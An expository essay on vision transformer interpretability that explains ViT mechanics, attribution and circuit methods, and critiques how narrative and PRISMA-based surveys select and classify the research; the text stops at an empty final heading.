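# How interpretability surveys and reading lists select and classify research on vision transformers

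## Vision transformers and the two kinds of study that explain them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) set out the standard design. Many researchers have since tried to find out why these models give the answers they do. Newcomers often find this work through surveys, which describe and group papers, or reading lists, which mostly link to them. To judge how a survey or list selects and classifies papers, a reader needs some knowledge of how a ViT works, how its training can vary, and what people mean when they claim to have explained one.

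### One image through the model

ViT-B/16 is a "Base"-size vision transformer that divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of height H and width W, divided into patches of side P, has N = HW/P² patches. A colour photograph of a zebra measuring 224 by 224 pixels therefore has 224 × 224 / 256 = 196 patches, in a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called the patch token. The model then adds a learned vector, the class token, to the front of the sequence. The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image and is used to gather information from all of it. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) lists the resulting sequence length for this model as 197 tokens. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, it would be 785.

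The sequence does not yet include where each patch came from, so the model adds a learned position embedding to each token. These embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, and the model has to learn from its training data that one patch sits above another.

The tokens now pass through 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network). Each attention block in ViT-Base contains 12 attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. For each token, the head compares the query with all the keys, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors, so the token for a patch on the zebra's neck can take in information from a patch on its flank. The MLP block processes each token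 separately.

Attention is thus the only route for information to pass between patches. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measured how much a very small ViT depends on that route, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet photographs. The ordinary model reached 78.2% accuracy, while a version with no attention blocks, which pooled the patches only at the end, still reached 69.2%. Local evidence seems to be enough for most of the model's accuracy on a task of that size, so an attention pattern may not be the reason for a prediction.

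Both kinds of block add their output to a token's existing vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The term comes from work on language models by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information from earlier layers to later ones. Because a token's final vector is a sum, researchers trying to explain the model can examine its terms separately. Leaving aside some rescaling between blocks, the class token's final vector is its starting value plus the contributions of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Finally, the classification head converts this vector into one score per class. For this photograph, the highest score should be for "zebra".

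### Four pretraining objectives

What a ViT learns depends on its pretraining objective as well as its architecture. The pretraining objective is the task its builders train it to do on a large set of images before they apply it to a particular job.

The original ViT learned from images labeled with a class, and training raised the model's score for that class. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used datasets ranging from 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes to 303 million in 18,000. Dataset size mattered a good deal, and their Large model did worse than their Base model when trained on the smallest dataset. To adapt a model to a new task, they replaced its classification head and trained it further, which is called fine-tuning.

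Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text and used them to train CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together. A batch of N images and N captions allows N² pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity between the two vectors in each real pair and lowers it for the rest. A user can then classify the zebra photograph with no further training by encoding a sentence such as "an image of a zebra" for each candidate class and picking the class whose vector is closest to the photograph's. The team trained three vision transformers and five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, as image encoders, so a study of CLIP is not necessarily a study of a ViT.

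DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, needs neither labels nor captions. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one picture, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's. The teacher gets only large crops, while the student also gets small ones, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights rather than the product of separate training, hence the name self-distillation. People were surprised that the class token's attention in the last layer traced the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that masks made from DINO's attention overlapped with the true object regions at a Jaccard score (shared area divided by combined area) of 45.9, against 27.3 for a supervised ViT. A claim about "attention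 in vision transformers" may therefore hold for one training objective and fail for another. The same caution applies to DINOv2, which *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes as DINO's direct successor.

The masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid a random 75% of the patches, which leaves 49 of 196 for the zebra image. The encoder, a ViT, processes only those 49, and a small decoder, used only during pretraining, predicts the pixels of the other 147. The proportion is high because a model could fill an isolated gap by extending the lines and textures around it. The features benefit considerably from further adaptation. With a ViT-Large, a linear classifier on the frozen features reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, while fine-tuning the whole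 model gave 84.9%.

The training objective also determines which outputs there are to explain. A supervised ViT produces class scores, and CLIP produces a similarity score between a picture and a sentence. DINO and MAE encoders produce no class scores until someone adds a classifier, so methods that explain class scores can't be applied to them before then.

### Two questions about one prediction

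If the model labels the photograph correctly, one researcher may want to know which patches mattered for the answer, and another which heads and MLP blocks computed it.

Work on the first question is called input attribution. It gives every patch or pixel a score, and the scores are drawn over the photograph as a heat map, called a saliency map. A good map would highlight the animal rather than the grass. *Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Kashefi, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) divides the general-purpose methods into three families. Gradient-based methods calculate how the "zebra" score would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. Perturbation-based methods hide parts of the picture and measure how far the score drops. Decomposition-based methods distribute the score backwards through the layers. Other techniques are specific to transformers, such as attention rollout,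 which multiplies attention weights together across layers.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that heat maps do not show the effect of attributes that have no particular location, such as an object's size or shape. A bright patch on a zebra's flank is equally consistent with a model that relies on stripes and one that relies on the outline of a horse-like body.

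Mechanistic interpretability addresses the second question. It studies a network's internal parts and computations, and usually tests its claims by intervening on them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses a zebra photograph as its example, along with a second version in which software has replaced the animal with plausible background. The model processes both versions, and the researchers store what each head and MLP block adds to the residual stream. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are those components and whose edges carry one component's output to a later one. Then they go through the edges one by one, replacing what each edge carries for the zebra picture with what it carries for the empty scene, a technique called activation patching. If the margin in favour of "zebra" hardly changes, they drop the edge.

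The remaining edges form a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a given behaviour. A circuit is faithful if the model restricted to it performs within a small margin ε of the full model. Using 128 images per class, Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in ViT-B that kept near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges. Circuits for the same class from different image samples overlapped only in part, with Jaccard scores of 0.6 to 0.8. They attribute this to redundancy in the model, though some of the difference may come from the change of images. In either case, it is safer to treat a circuit found for a class such as zebra as one of several possible circuits.

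Better evidence comes from changing a model's behaviour. An attack that pastes large text over a picture can make CLIP name the written word instead of the object. Suppressing the circuit for this error cut the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have that effect on the attack.

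Heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for finer units. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original activations from those features. In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) expand vectors of 768 numbers into dictionaries of 49,152 features. "A few" active features can mean hundreds, since they report 500 or more per patch in one CLIP model, compared with 12 to 74 per token in a small language model. A researcher then looks at the images that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "stripes". Naming a feature doesn't show that the model uses it to recognise zebras, which has to be tested with an intervention.

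A single calculation can address both questions. Gandelsman and colleagues write the attention contribution to CLIP's image vector as a sum of terms c(i, l, h), one for each token i, layer l and head h. Summing the terms over layers and heads gives each patch a total that can be compared with the text "zebra" to produce a heat map. Summing them over patches instead gives a total for each head. By searching for text descriptions that cover most of the variation in a head's output, the team found heads in a ViT-Large that specialise in colours, shapes, textures and counting. For a photograph of a zebra, the first sum would locate the animal, and the second could help show whether texture or shape contributed more.

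They also tested these roles on Waterbirds, a dataset in which a bird's background misleadingly predicts its type. Removing the heads associated with the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 48% to 73%. The method counts only what a component adds directly to the output, so it leaves out what early layers contribute by feeding later ones. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that the sum does not apply directly to ViTs with other forms of attention, such as window attention, and sets out to extend it.

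Oddities in attention maps sometimes reflect how the model computes. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that ViTs turn some patches in dull background areas into tokens with unusually large vectors and use them for internal computation. These tokens can appear on an attention map as bright spots in an empty sky, and a reader might conclude that the sky mattered. They trained models with extra tokens, called registers, which take over that role and make the maps smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the large vectors to particular neurons and edits those neurons' activations instead, without retraining the model. It is less clear how general the problem is. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares architectures, but it counts the top 2% of tokens in each model as outliers, so every model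 has some by definition.

### Selecting papers and classifying them

An inclusion criterion is a rule that a paper must meet to be included in a survey. It might admit only peer-reviewed work, or only papers that propose a new way to explain an image classifier. The second rule could well exclude the original paper on registers, because that paper proposes a change to the model.

A survey can also miss a paper before anyone applies the rule, because the search never finds it. A search of titles and abstracts for "vision transformer" together with either "interpretability" or "explainability" would find the work on zebra circuits but miss Gandelsman and colleagues, whose title and abstract mention CLIP but never use the phrase "vision transformer". It would also miss the DINO and register papers, whose abstracts contain neither "interpretability" nor "explainability". Readers of the survey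 would have no sign of these omissions unless it reported its search and exclusions, as the PRISMA reporting standard (unrelated to the toolkit of that name) recommends.

A taxonomy is the set of headings under which a survey arranges the papers it has already selected. It determines where readers will look and which papers appear together. Kashefi and colleagues sort their material into common attribution methods, attention-based methods, pruning-based methods, inherently explainable models and methods for other tasks. None of those headings would lead a reader to expect work on circuits or sparse autoencoders. The CLIP decomposition could go under attention because it works on attention heads, but a reader looking for CLIP heat maps might not look there. If it were filed under image-text models, someone who wanted to know what attention heads do would miss it. Both placements are correct,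 and only listing the paper twice or adding a cross-reference would serve both readers.

A reader can find a misfiled paper by going through the whole survey, but can't find one that the search or the selection criterion excluded. This makes gaps hard to interpret. If a reader finds no circuit studies of masked autoencoders in a survey, there may be none, the search terms may have missed them, or they may be listed under an unrelated heading.

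## Narrative reviews of explainable vision transformers

A narrative review is a survey whose authors choose papers by their own judgement rather than through a repeatable search. In November 2023, Kashefi and colleagues posted one devoted entirely to vision transformers, with "A Comprehensive Review" in its subtitle. Their selection matters because a newcomer who starts with this review may assume it covers the whole field.

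### Selection without a reported search

Kashefi and colleagues don't report a literature search. They name no database, search terms or date range, and don't say how many papers they considered or excluded. They state only that they covered techniques "tailored to vision transformers", described the "more representative" ones in detail, and concentrated on classification. They don't explain what makes a method representative.

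They do call their categorisation "systematic", which fairly describes the sorting, but they don't explain how they found the papers, as a systematic review would. Their taxonomy diagram contains 28 methods, and their bibliography has nearly 80 entries, many of them for datasets, software and background. A reader can't tell whether the 28 methods were most of the literature in 2023 or a small part of it.

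### The five groups

The diagram sorts the 28 methods as follows.

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Common attribution | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LRP, ViT Shapley |
| Attention-based | Raw Attention, Attention Rollout, Attention Flow, Partial LRP, Grad-SAM, Beyond Attention, TAM, Beyond Intuition |
| Pruning-based | IA-RED², X-Pruner, Vision DiffMask, DynamicViT, EViT, Patch Slimming, HVT |
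| Inherently explainable | ViT-NeT, Understanding Patch Interactions, ViT-CX, R-Cut |
| Other tasks | DINO, Generic Attention-model, eX-ViT, Concept-Transformer, ATMAN |

Common attribution methods began as tools for neural networks in general. Some work on a ViT unchanged, while others need adapting. Shapley values, for instance, divide a prediction's score among the parts of the input according to how much each part adds to many different subsets of the others. Calculating them for a large model takes a lot of computation. ViT Shapley reduces this by masking attention so that the ViT can process an incomplete image, and training a separate model to estimate the values.

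The attention-based group starts with the raw attention weights and moves on to methods that combine them with other signals. Beyond Attention, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, is a good example. For each block b it computes

Ā(b) = I + E[(∇A(b) ⊙ R(b))⁺]

and then multiplies the results across all B blocks: C = Ā(1) · Ā(2) · … · Ā(B). Here ∇A(b) is the gradient linking the block's attention to the score of a chosen class, and R(b) is the attention's relevance to that class, which layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) finds by passing the score backwards through the network. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, keeps the positive values and averages them over the heads (E). The identity matrix I accounts for the residual stream. Because the gradient belongs to one class, the map for "zebra" can differ from the map for "elephant" on the same photograph. Kashefi and colleagues mark four of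 the eight attention-based methods as class-specific in this way. The other four, attention rollout among them, give one map per image whatever the class.

The groups are defined by different criteria. The first two depend on how a method computes its explanation, the pruning group on what a method removes from the model, and the last on what the model is for. One paper can therefore fit several groups, and closely related papers can appear in different ones. For example, Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended Beyond Attention to models that combine images and text. Their extension, the Generic Attention-model, appears under other tasks, in a different group from Beyond Attention.

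Kashefi and colleagues define the inherently explainable group as models that explain themselves, for example through decision trees. ViT-NeT fits this definition because it attaches a tree of learned prototypes to a ViT and decides by following the branches. But ViT-CX is a masking method that explains an existing ViT, and R-Cut also produces heat maps by extracting class information from a ViT's intermediate layers. Both would fit better among the attribution methods.

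### Pruning methods whose authors made no claim to explain

Pruning removes parts of a model, or some of the tokens passing through it, usually to reduce the computation it needs. Kashefi and colleagues divide the pruning methods into explicitly explainable, implicitly explainable and possibly explainable ones.

Papers that explicitly aim to explain a model's output, such as Vision DiffMask, are easy to accept in these reviews. Vision DiffMask adds a gate to each layer and trains the gates to remove as many image patches as possible while keeping the output the same. The remaining patches may be the ones the output depends on, and the gates' probabilities form a heat map.

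DynamicViT and EViT, the implicit cases, are designed for speed, but their developers also showed which patches the model keeps. Kashefi and colleagues note that DynamicViT tends to keep patches near the centre of the image, and call this reasonable because most objects are there. But a pruner that had only learned to favour the centre would produce equally convincing pictures, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

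The remaining methods, Patch Slimming and HVT, are the "possibly explainable" ones. Patch Slimming finds the most informative patches in the last layer and works backwards, using them to decide which patches earlier layers should keep. HVT shortens the sequence in stages by pooling tokens, and does not use a class token. Kashefi and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these methods made no claim about explainability, but argue that a model that concentrates on key patches might reveal which visual features matter. This is plausible for Patch Slimming but less clearly so for HVT, since pooling merges tokens instead of selecting patches, and a merged token doesn't point to any one of the patches that went into it.

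The supporting numbers concern only efficiency. On DeiT-S, a small ViT, Patch Slimming and HVT each cut computation by 47.8%, lowering ImageNet accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 points respectively. Neither method produced explanations. Kashefi and colleagues compare six of the seven pruning methods on computation, accuracy and throughput, and acknowledge that hardly anyone has measured explanation quality.

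In defence of the choice, a search for "explainability" could well have missed both papers, and someone who knows the field may see a use for a method that its inventors overlooked. The label "possibly" is also fair. But the same reasoning would admit many other papers. Darcet and colleagues had shown by September 2023 that adding registers to a ViT makes its attention maps smoother, which contributes more directly to explanation than anything known about HVT, yet the review omits their paper. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, a 2023 preprint by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, appears only as evidence that people have applied Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients to transformers. It isn't in the taxonomy, even though its title matches the review's subject. No rule that admits HVT would explain why the diagram leaves out these two papers.

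### DINO as an "other task"

Kashefi and colleagues introduce their last group as methods for explaining ViTs on tasks beyond classification, but the group includes DINO. DINO is a way of training a ViT without labels, so it is neither a task nor a method of explanation. They include it because its attention maps preserve the meaningful regions of an image, and they suggest these maps could serve as explanations.

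The comparison of DINO with a supervised ViT showed that raw attention maps depend on the training objective, and this finding would have been more useful to readers in the attention-based group. There they learn only that raw attention weights become less reliable as a network gets deeper, and the comparison table lists the models used as ViT and DeiT, both normally trained on labelled images. Because DINO is filed elsewhere, a newcomer could easily mistake a result about supervised models for one about all ViTs.

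The group seems to have been used for leftover methods. Kashefi and colleagues connect only two of its five members with a particular task: eX-ViT with segmentation, and the Generic Attention-model with answering questions about images. Their descriptions of ATMAN and Concept-Transformer mention no task.

### What the focus on classification leaves out

Kashefi and colleagues justify their focus by noting in a footnote that it is straightforward to add layers on top of a ViT for other tasks. They are right about the model, but explaining its output for those tasks is less straightforward. A detector outputs boxes and a segmentation model labels every pixel, so someone has to decide which of the many outputs a heat map should explain. Kashefi and colleagues partly concede this in their closing discussion, where they describe work on explaining multimodal and generative vision models as only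 beginning.

Among papers on pretraining objectives, the review's bibliography includes the DINO paper but not the original CLIP paper or the one on masked autoencoders, although both date from 2021. The review mentions CLIP as one of the models used to test Beyond Intuition. It leaves out the fact that masked autoencoders produce no class scores to explain.

Studies of internal mechanism are largely absent too. The closest work in the taxonomy is Ma and colleagues' study of patch interactions, which measured how widely each patch exchanges information and found that patches on the main object tend to draw on a smaller area than patches in the background. The taxonomy has no group for work such as Ghiasi and colleagues' *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), which visualises what ViTs have learned. Kashefi and colleagues cite it once, in their closing discussion, where they remark that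 attribution has received more attention than feature visualisation and that future studies could correct this.

Their ten headings for evaluating explanations also cover only ways to score attributions. Deletion tests, for example, remove the highest-scoring pixels and track how fast the prediction falls, while the pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. None of the ten would help a reader judge a claim about what an attention head computes.

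Some of the omissions are probably due to timing. The register paper came out about two months before the review. Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP and *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations* (2023) date from the same autumn, and neither is in the bibliography. The register paper did soon reach people who work on heat maps, since *FovEx* (2024), which proposes an explanation method for ViTs and convolutional networks, cites it.

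Kashefi and colleagues omit *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021, early enough to be included. It concerns language models, but so did the original papers on attention rollout, attention flow and partial LRP, which the review includes. Kashefi and colleagues probably left it out because they understood "explainability" as the study of which inputs mattered. That scope is defensible for a review, but it is narrower than their introduction suggests, since they write there of exploring the "inner working procedure" of these models.

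### Three other reviews

Other reviews limit their scope by field of use, type of model or task. *Interpretable Medical Imagery Diagnosis with Self-Attentive Transformers* (Lai, 2023) covers ViTs in medicine. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) covers large vision models that are trained once and reused for many purposes. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers any kind of network that recognises what is in an image.

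The table compares all four reviews. Its last column includes probing, which means training a small classifier on a model's activations to test whether they carry particular information.

| Review | Stated selection method | Number of papers | Classes | Circuits, SAEs and probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashefi and colleagues | "Representative" ViT methods; no search | No total; 28 methods in the diagram | Five groups | No class for any of them |
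| Lai | "Concise review"; no search | No total; 83 references in the journal version | Black-box and interpretable ViTs | Concept activation vectors, which resemble probing; no circuits or SAEs |
| Kazmierczak and colleagues | "Comprehensive corpus"; no search described in the abstract | None given in the abstract | Architectural characteristics | None named in the abstract |
| Wan and colleagues | No search | No total | Four dimensions | "Probing" only in the sense of testing with chosen inputs; no circuits or SAEs |

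Lai divides medical ViTs into those used as black boxes and those that come with some explanation. xViTCOS, a typical member of the interpretable group, screens chest images for COVID-19 and uses the method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf to highlight the regions behind each decision. COVID-ViT, like HVT, is a paper about performance listed under explanation. Lai reports only that it classified lung scans better than a convolutional network.

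Of the four reviews, Lai's comes closest to covering probing, because it describes concept activation vectors. To build one, a researcher collects images that show a concept, such as a type of lesion, and a set of unrelated images, then trains a classifier to distinguish the model's activations for the two sets. The classifier's coefficients give a direction that represents the concept, and the researcher can then test how much a diagnosis depends on it. Lai recommends the technique for medicine because specialists can choose the concepts without studying the network. The technique is hard to find from the section headings because it appears as a subsection under Grad-CAM, a heat-map method to which it isn't closely related. Lai's journal version (2024) keeps the same arrangement.

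Lai also compares seven ways of explaining transformers, all of which are among the 28 that Kashefi and colleagues list. The two preprints appeared two months apart, so this overlap is some evidence that informed reviewers agree on the core of the attribution literature, though both may have drawn on the same earlier comparisons. Beyond Intuition scores highest in Lai's table, with a pixel accuracy of 82.15 against 67.87 for raw attention. Lai does not name the dataset. Kashefi and colleagues describe the same four metrics, citing the Beyond Intuition paper, so the figures may well come from that method's developers.

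In *Explainability and vision foundation models* (*Information Fusion*, October 2025), Kazmierczak and colleagues observe that foundation models are difficult to explain yet increasingly useful for building explainable systems. They first compiled a corpus of papers that connect foundation models with explainability, then sorted it by architecture. The abstract mentions no databases or screening rules, so it isn't enough to class the survey as systematic, although compiling a corpus sounds more deliberate than selecting representative methods.

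The scope also includes two kinds of paper that a student of ViTs would want to keep separate. One paper might study what CLIP's attention heads do, while another might use CLIP to label the concepts in a training set for a different, more transparent model. Both connect foundation models with explainability, but only the first examines how a ViT works. Wan and colleagues discuss the two kinds under separate headings.

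### Four dimensions in place of groups

Wan and colleagues call their paper a "systematic review", but here too "systematic" describes how they classify papers. They mention selection only once, to say that they chose "influential works from each year" among earlier surveys. They don't define "influential" or give a similar rule for choosing the explanation methods that make up most of the paper.

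The classification is still a real improvement on a list of groups. Each method gets a label on four dimensions:

- Intent is passive if the method explains a model that somebody has already trained, and active if the model's designers built the explanation in.
- Object is what the explanation covers: one image (local), a category or concept (semi-local), or the whole model (global).
- Presentation is the form of the explanation, such as a score, a heat map, a graph, a named concept or an example image.
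- Methodology follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". A method may find associations, intervene on the model, or ask what would have happened had the input been different.

The labels aren't exclusive, so a method can appear in several places. ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by matching parts of it to learned prototypes, is active in intent. Its object is patches and the concepts they represent, it presents both similarity scores and example images, and it works by association. Kashefi and colleagues group ViT-NeT with ViT-CX and R-Cut, but the intent dimension would separate it from them.

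A circuit study would fit this scheme quite well. The work on zebra circuits, for example, would be classed as passive and semi-local, with a graph as its presentation and intervention as its methodology. But the paper includes no circuit studies, and its discussion of intervention mostly covers methods that constrain a model during training, such as losses that push each filter towards a single object part. It also includes Network Dissection there, even though that method measures how well a network's units match human concepts and doesn't alter the network. Wan and colleagues' categories for global explanations cover whole models and neurons, but not attention heads. They remark that research on the main body of recognition models is at an early stage and mostly concerns the top layers, but they report no search to support this.

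The four dimensions describe only the explanation. They don't record whether a heat map came from a convolutional network or a ViT, or whether the ViT learned from labels, captions or masked images. DINO would be even harder to classify by these dimensions than by the five groups, because it doesn't produce explanations of its own.

### What judgement offers and what it costs

The main argument for narrative reviews is that they can include new work quickly. R-Cut appeared as a preprint in July 2023, and the review by Kashefi and colleagues included it four months later. A rule limiting the review to peer-reviewed papers would have excluded both R-Cut and ATMAN, another preprint from that year. Because researchers in this field read and build on preprints, such a rule could make a review out of date before it is published.

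Reviewers who select papers by judgement can also include ones that a keyword search would miss, such as Patch Slimming, and can devote their pages to the methods they think worth learning. A student who wants to understand how attribution methods for ViTs developed from raw attention to Beyond Attention will probably learn more from eight connected descriptions than from a complete list of several hundred papers.

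Gaps in these narrative reviews are hard to interpret. As far as their texts and abstracts show, none of the four has a class for circuits or sparse autoencoders, and none reports a search that would help to explain why. Later authors may also guess at what a review left unstated. In a table of earlier surveys, Wan and colleagues give 2021–2023 as the period of the literature that Kashefi and colleagues cover. Kashefi and colleagues state no period, and their own comparison table includes raw attention (2017), partial LRP (2019) and attention rollout (2020). Wan and colleagues' table also lists Fantozzi and Naldi's 2024 review of transformer explainability, which follows PRISMA, but does not distinguish it from reviews that report no search.

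Reviewers could avoid most of this problem by describing their methods, and they could still work quickly and rely on expert judgement. Kashefi and colleagues could have kept all 28 of their choices and added a paragraph on where they looked, when they stopped and why they made an exception for Patch Slimming and HVT. Anyone updating the review could then have started from November 2023. As it is, they would have to repeat the whole search without knowing how it was done.

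## Reviews that document their search and screening

PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), which comes from medicine, is the best-known standard for documenting how reviewers found and rejected papers. Some reviews of transformer research have adopted it, so readers can check what the searches could have found and, in part, what they missed.

### The steps of a PRISMA review

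*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram template. The checklist covers what reviewers should report, not how they should search, so a reviewer could meet the standard by fully describing a poor search. Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge a review's quality.

Ali, Mohsen and Shah (2023) reviewed how researchers had used ViTs on images of lung cancer. Their small review, *Improving diagnosis and prognosis of lung cancer using vision transformers*, followed PRISMA-ScR, the version of PRISMA for scoping reviews, which map what a field contains. They searched PubMed, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar on 21 December 2022. The date matters because databases keep growing. Their query combined terms for the disease with terms for the model, and they printed the exact search strings in an appendix.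 They took only the first 150 results from Google Scholar because later ones were rarely relevant.

The search returned 314 records. In PRISMA terms, a record is a database's entry for a paper, so an article listed in two databases counts as two records. Removing 92 duplicates left 222. Two reviewers independently compared the titles and abstracts with the inclusion criteria and rejected 183, which left 39. They read those papers in full, rejected eight more, and added three by following references, for a final total of 34. A PRISMA flow diagram shows such numbers in a series of boxes, so readers can see how many papers were removed at each stage.

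Written selection criteria also let readers catch mistakes. Ali and colleagues say they considered only peer-reviewed journal articles, conference papers and book chapters, yet one of their 34 studies is a thesis. The mistake is small, but readers couldn't have noticed it if the review hadn't stated its criteria.

Some PRISMA items don't suit machine learning. Page and colleagues wrote the checklist mainly for reviews of health treatments, and several items concern the risk of bias in each study and the certainty of the combined evidence. Other items apply to any field. Reviewers should give the full search strategy for every database, say how many people screened each record, and cite papers that seemed to qualify but didn't. They should also say where to find the protocol, the plan they wrote before starting, or that there wasn't one.

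### One query and 95 papers

Fantozzi and Naldi (2024), in *The Explainability of Transformers*, reviewed explanation methods for all kinds of transformers, including language models. They aimed to cover "the whole production since the inception of the research efforts" on the topic. They searched a single database, Scopus, for "explainability AND transformers" and last accessed it on 16 February 2024.

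The query returned 279 records, probably including some irrelevant papers, because the query was short and "transformer" also has a meaning in electrical engineering. The reviewers first removed records of whole conferences. They then read the abstracts and kept papers about explaining transformer neural networks. Finally, they read the full texts and removed papers that mentioned transformers in the abstract but didn't deal with them, and papers that neither proposed nor analysed an explanation technique. This left 95 papers.

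Their account is much fuller than any in the narrative reviews, but it omits some items on PRISMA's checklist. They don't say which fields of the Scopus entries they searched, how many people screened the papers, or whether they had a protocol. They don't name any papers that seemed to qualify but were excluded. They also don't report assessing the risk of bias in the 95 papers, so inclusion means only that a paper matched the query and passed the screening, not that its explanations are good.

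The review appeared on 4 April 2024, seven weeks after the last access to Scopus, so documenting the search didn't make it slow. That weakens the case for omitting a search record to keep up with a fast-moving field.

Most of the 95 papers apply existing techniques, sometimes with small changes, to problems such as hate speech, driver distraction and DNA methylation. Fantozzi and Naldi also describe many methods from outside the 95. Their table of papers on transformers lists 95 different references. Attention rollout, ViT-CX, TAM and Beyond Intuition are not among them and appear only in a separate table of original techniques.

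The reviewers explain that they included the original version of a technique even if it wasn't designed for transformers. This accounts for general tools such as Grad-CAM, but not for ViT-CX, which was designed for ViTs. A likely source for the missing methods is the bibliography of a paper that the search did find. Englebert and colleagues' study of Transformer Input Sampling, one of the 95, compares its method with all four of them. Following references is good practice, but under PRISMA, reviewers should report it. Without that information, the review documents where the 95 papers came from but not how it found some of the methods most useful to a student of ViTs.

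### Four classes in place of five

Fantozzi and Naldi started from the five groups of Kashefi and colleagues but objected that they rely on a "mixture of criteria". They replaced the groups with four classes (activation, attention, gradient and perturbation) and allowed combinations. Activation methods, such as LRP, use the outputs of neurons. The other three classes use attention weights, gradients and altered inputs, respectively.

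The table gives their count of papers for each class. Many papers use several techniques, so the numbers add up to more than 95.

| Class or combination | Papers |
|---|---|
| Attention | 38 |
| Perturbation | 27 |
| Gradient | 14 |
| Activation | 12 |
| Attention + gradient | 10 |
| Gradient + perturbation | 8 |
| Activation + attention | 5 |
| Activation + gradient | 3 |
| Activation + perturbation | 3 |
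| Attention + perturbation | 2 |

The classes rank differently by citations. The five papers that combine activation and attention have 243 citations in total, while the 38 in the attention class have 123. One of the five is Chefer, Gur and Wolf's "Beyond Attention" paper, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

ViT-CX is one method that the new classes describe better. Kashefi and colleagues call it inherently explainable, while Fantozzi and Naldi class it as activation plus perturbation, which matches how it works. ViT-CX takes the patch vectors from a late part of the model and splits them into slices, one for each dimension. It enlarges each slice to the size of the image and rescales its values to between 0 and 1 to make a mask. It clusters similar masks to save computation, then runs the model on the masked images, with added noise, and combines the results into a heat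 map. A reader who wants to explain an already trained ViT would look for ViT-CX under the new label but probably not under the old one.

Integrated Gradients moves too, from common attribution to gradient plus perturbation. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and computes a relevance score for each input value i:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's output for one class, and α runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the photograph). In practice, researchers replace the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 intermediate images. The word "gradient" in the new label is clearly right, but "perturbation" is more debatable, because the method fades in the whole image and never hides one part to see how the output changes. Fantozzi and Naldi themselves call Integrated Gradients a gradient-based method elsewhere in the review. Kashefi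 and colleagues' label is also useful, because it shows that the method predates transformers and works on other networks.

The new scheme is also inconsistent. Fantozzi and Naldi say they classify methods by the architectural components the methods use. Attention is a component, but a gradient is a quantity calculated from the model, and perturbation is something a researcher does to the input. They also place Beyond Attention under activation plus attention, although its formula multiplies LRP relevance by the gradient of the attention matrix. By their own definitions, it should have a triple label, as TAM and Beyond Intuition do.

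Pruning is no longer a class in the later review. Of the seven pruning methods in Kashefi and colleagues' diagram, only X-Pruner appears there, and it is listed under activation because its developers used LRP to visualise relevance. Patch Slimming and HVT are absent. Concept activation vectors, the technique closest to probing, are also listed under activation. There is no class for circuits or sparse autoencoders, and the activation class doesn't make up for this because it mostly covers ways to score the input.

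Fantozzi and Naldi documented their search, but their account of earlier surveys still contains at least one error. They write that all of these surveys stopped at 2022 or before, yet the one by Kashefi and colleagues includes R-Cut, a preprint from July 2023. They also write that Kashefi and colleagues covered 35 papers. The diagram in that review shows 28 methods, though the two figures may count different things.

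### Eight studies and two queries

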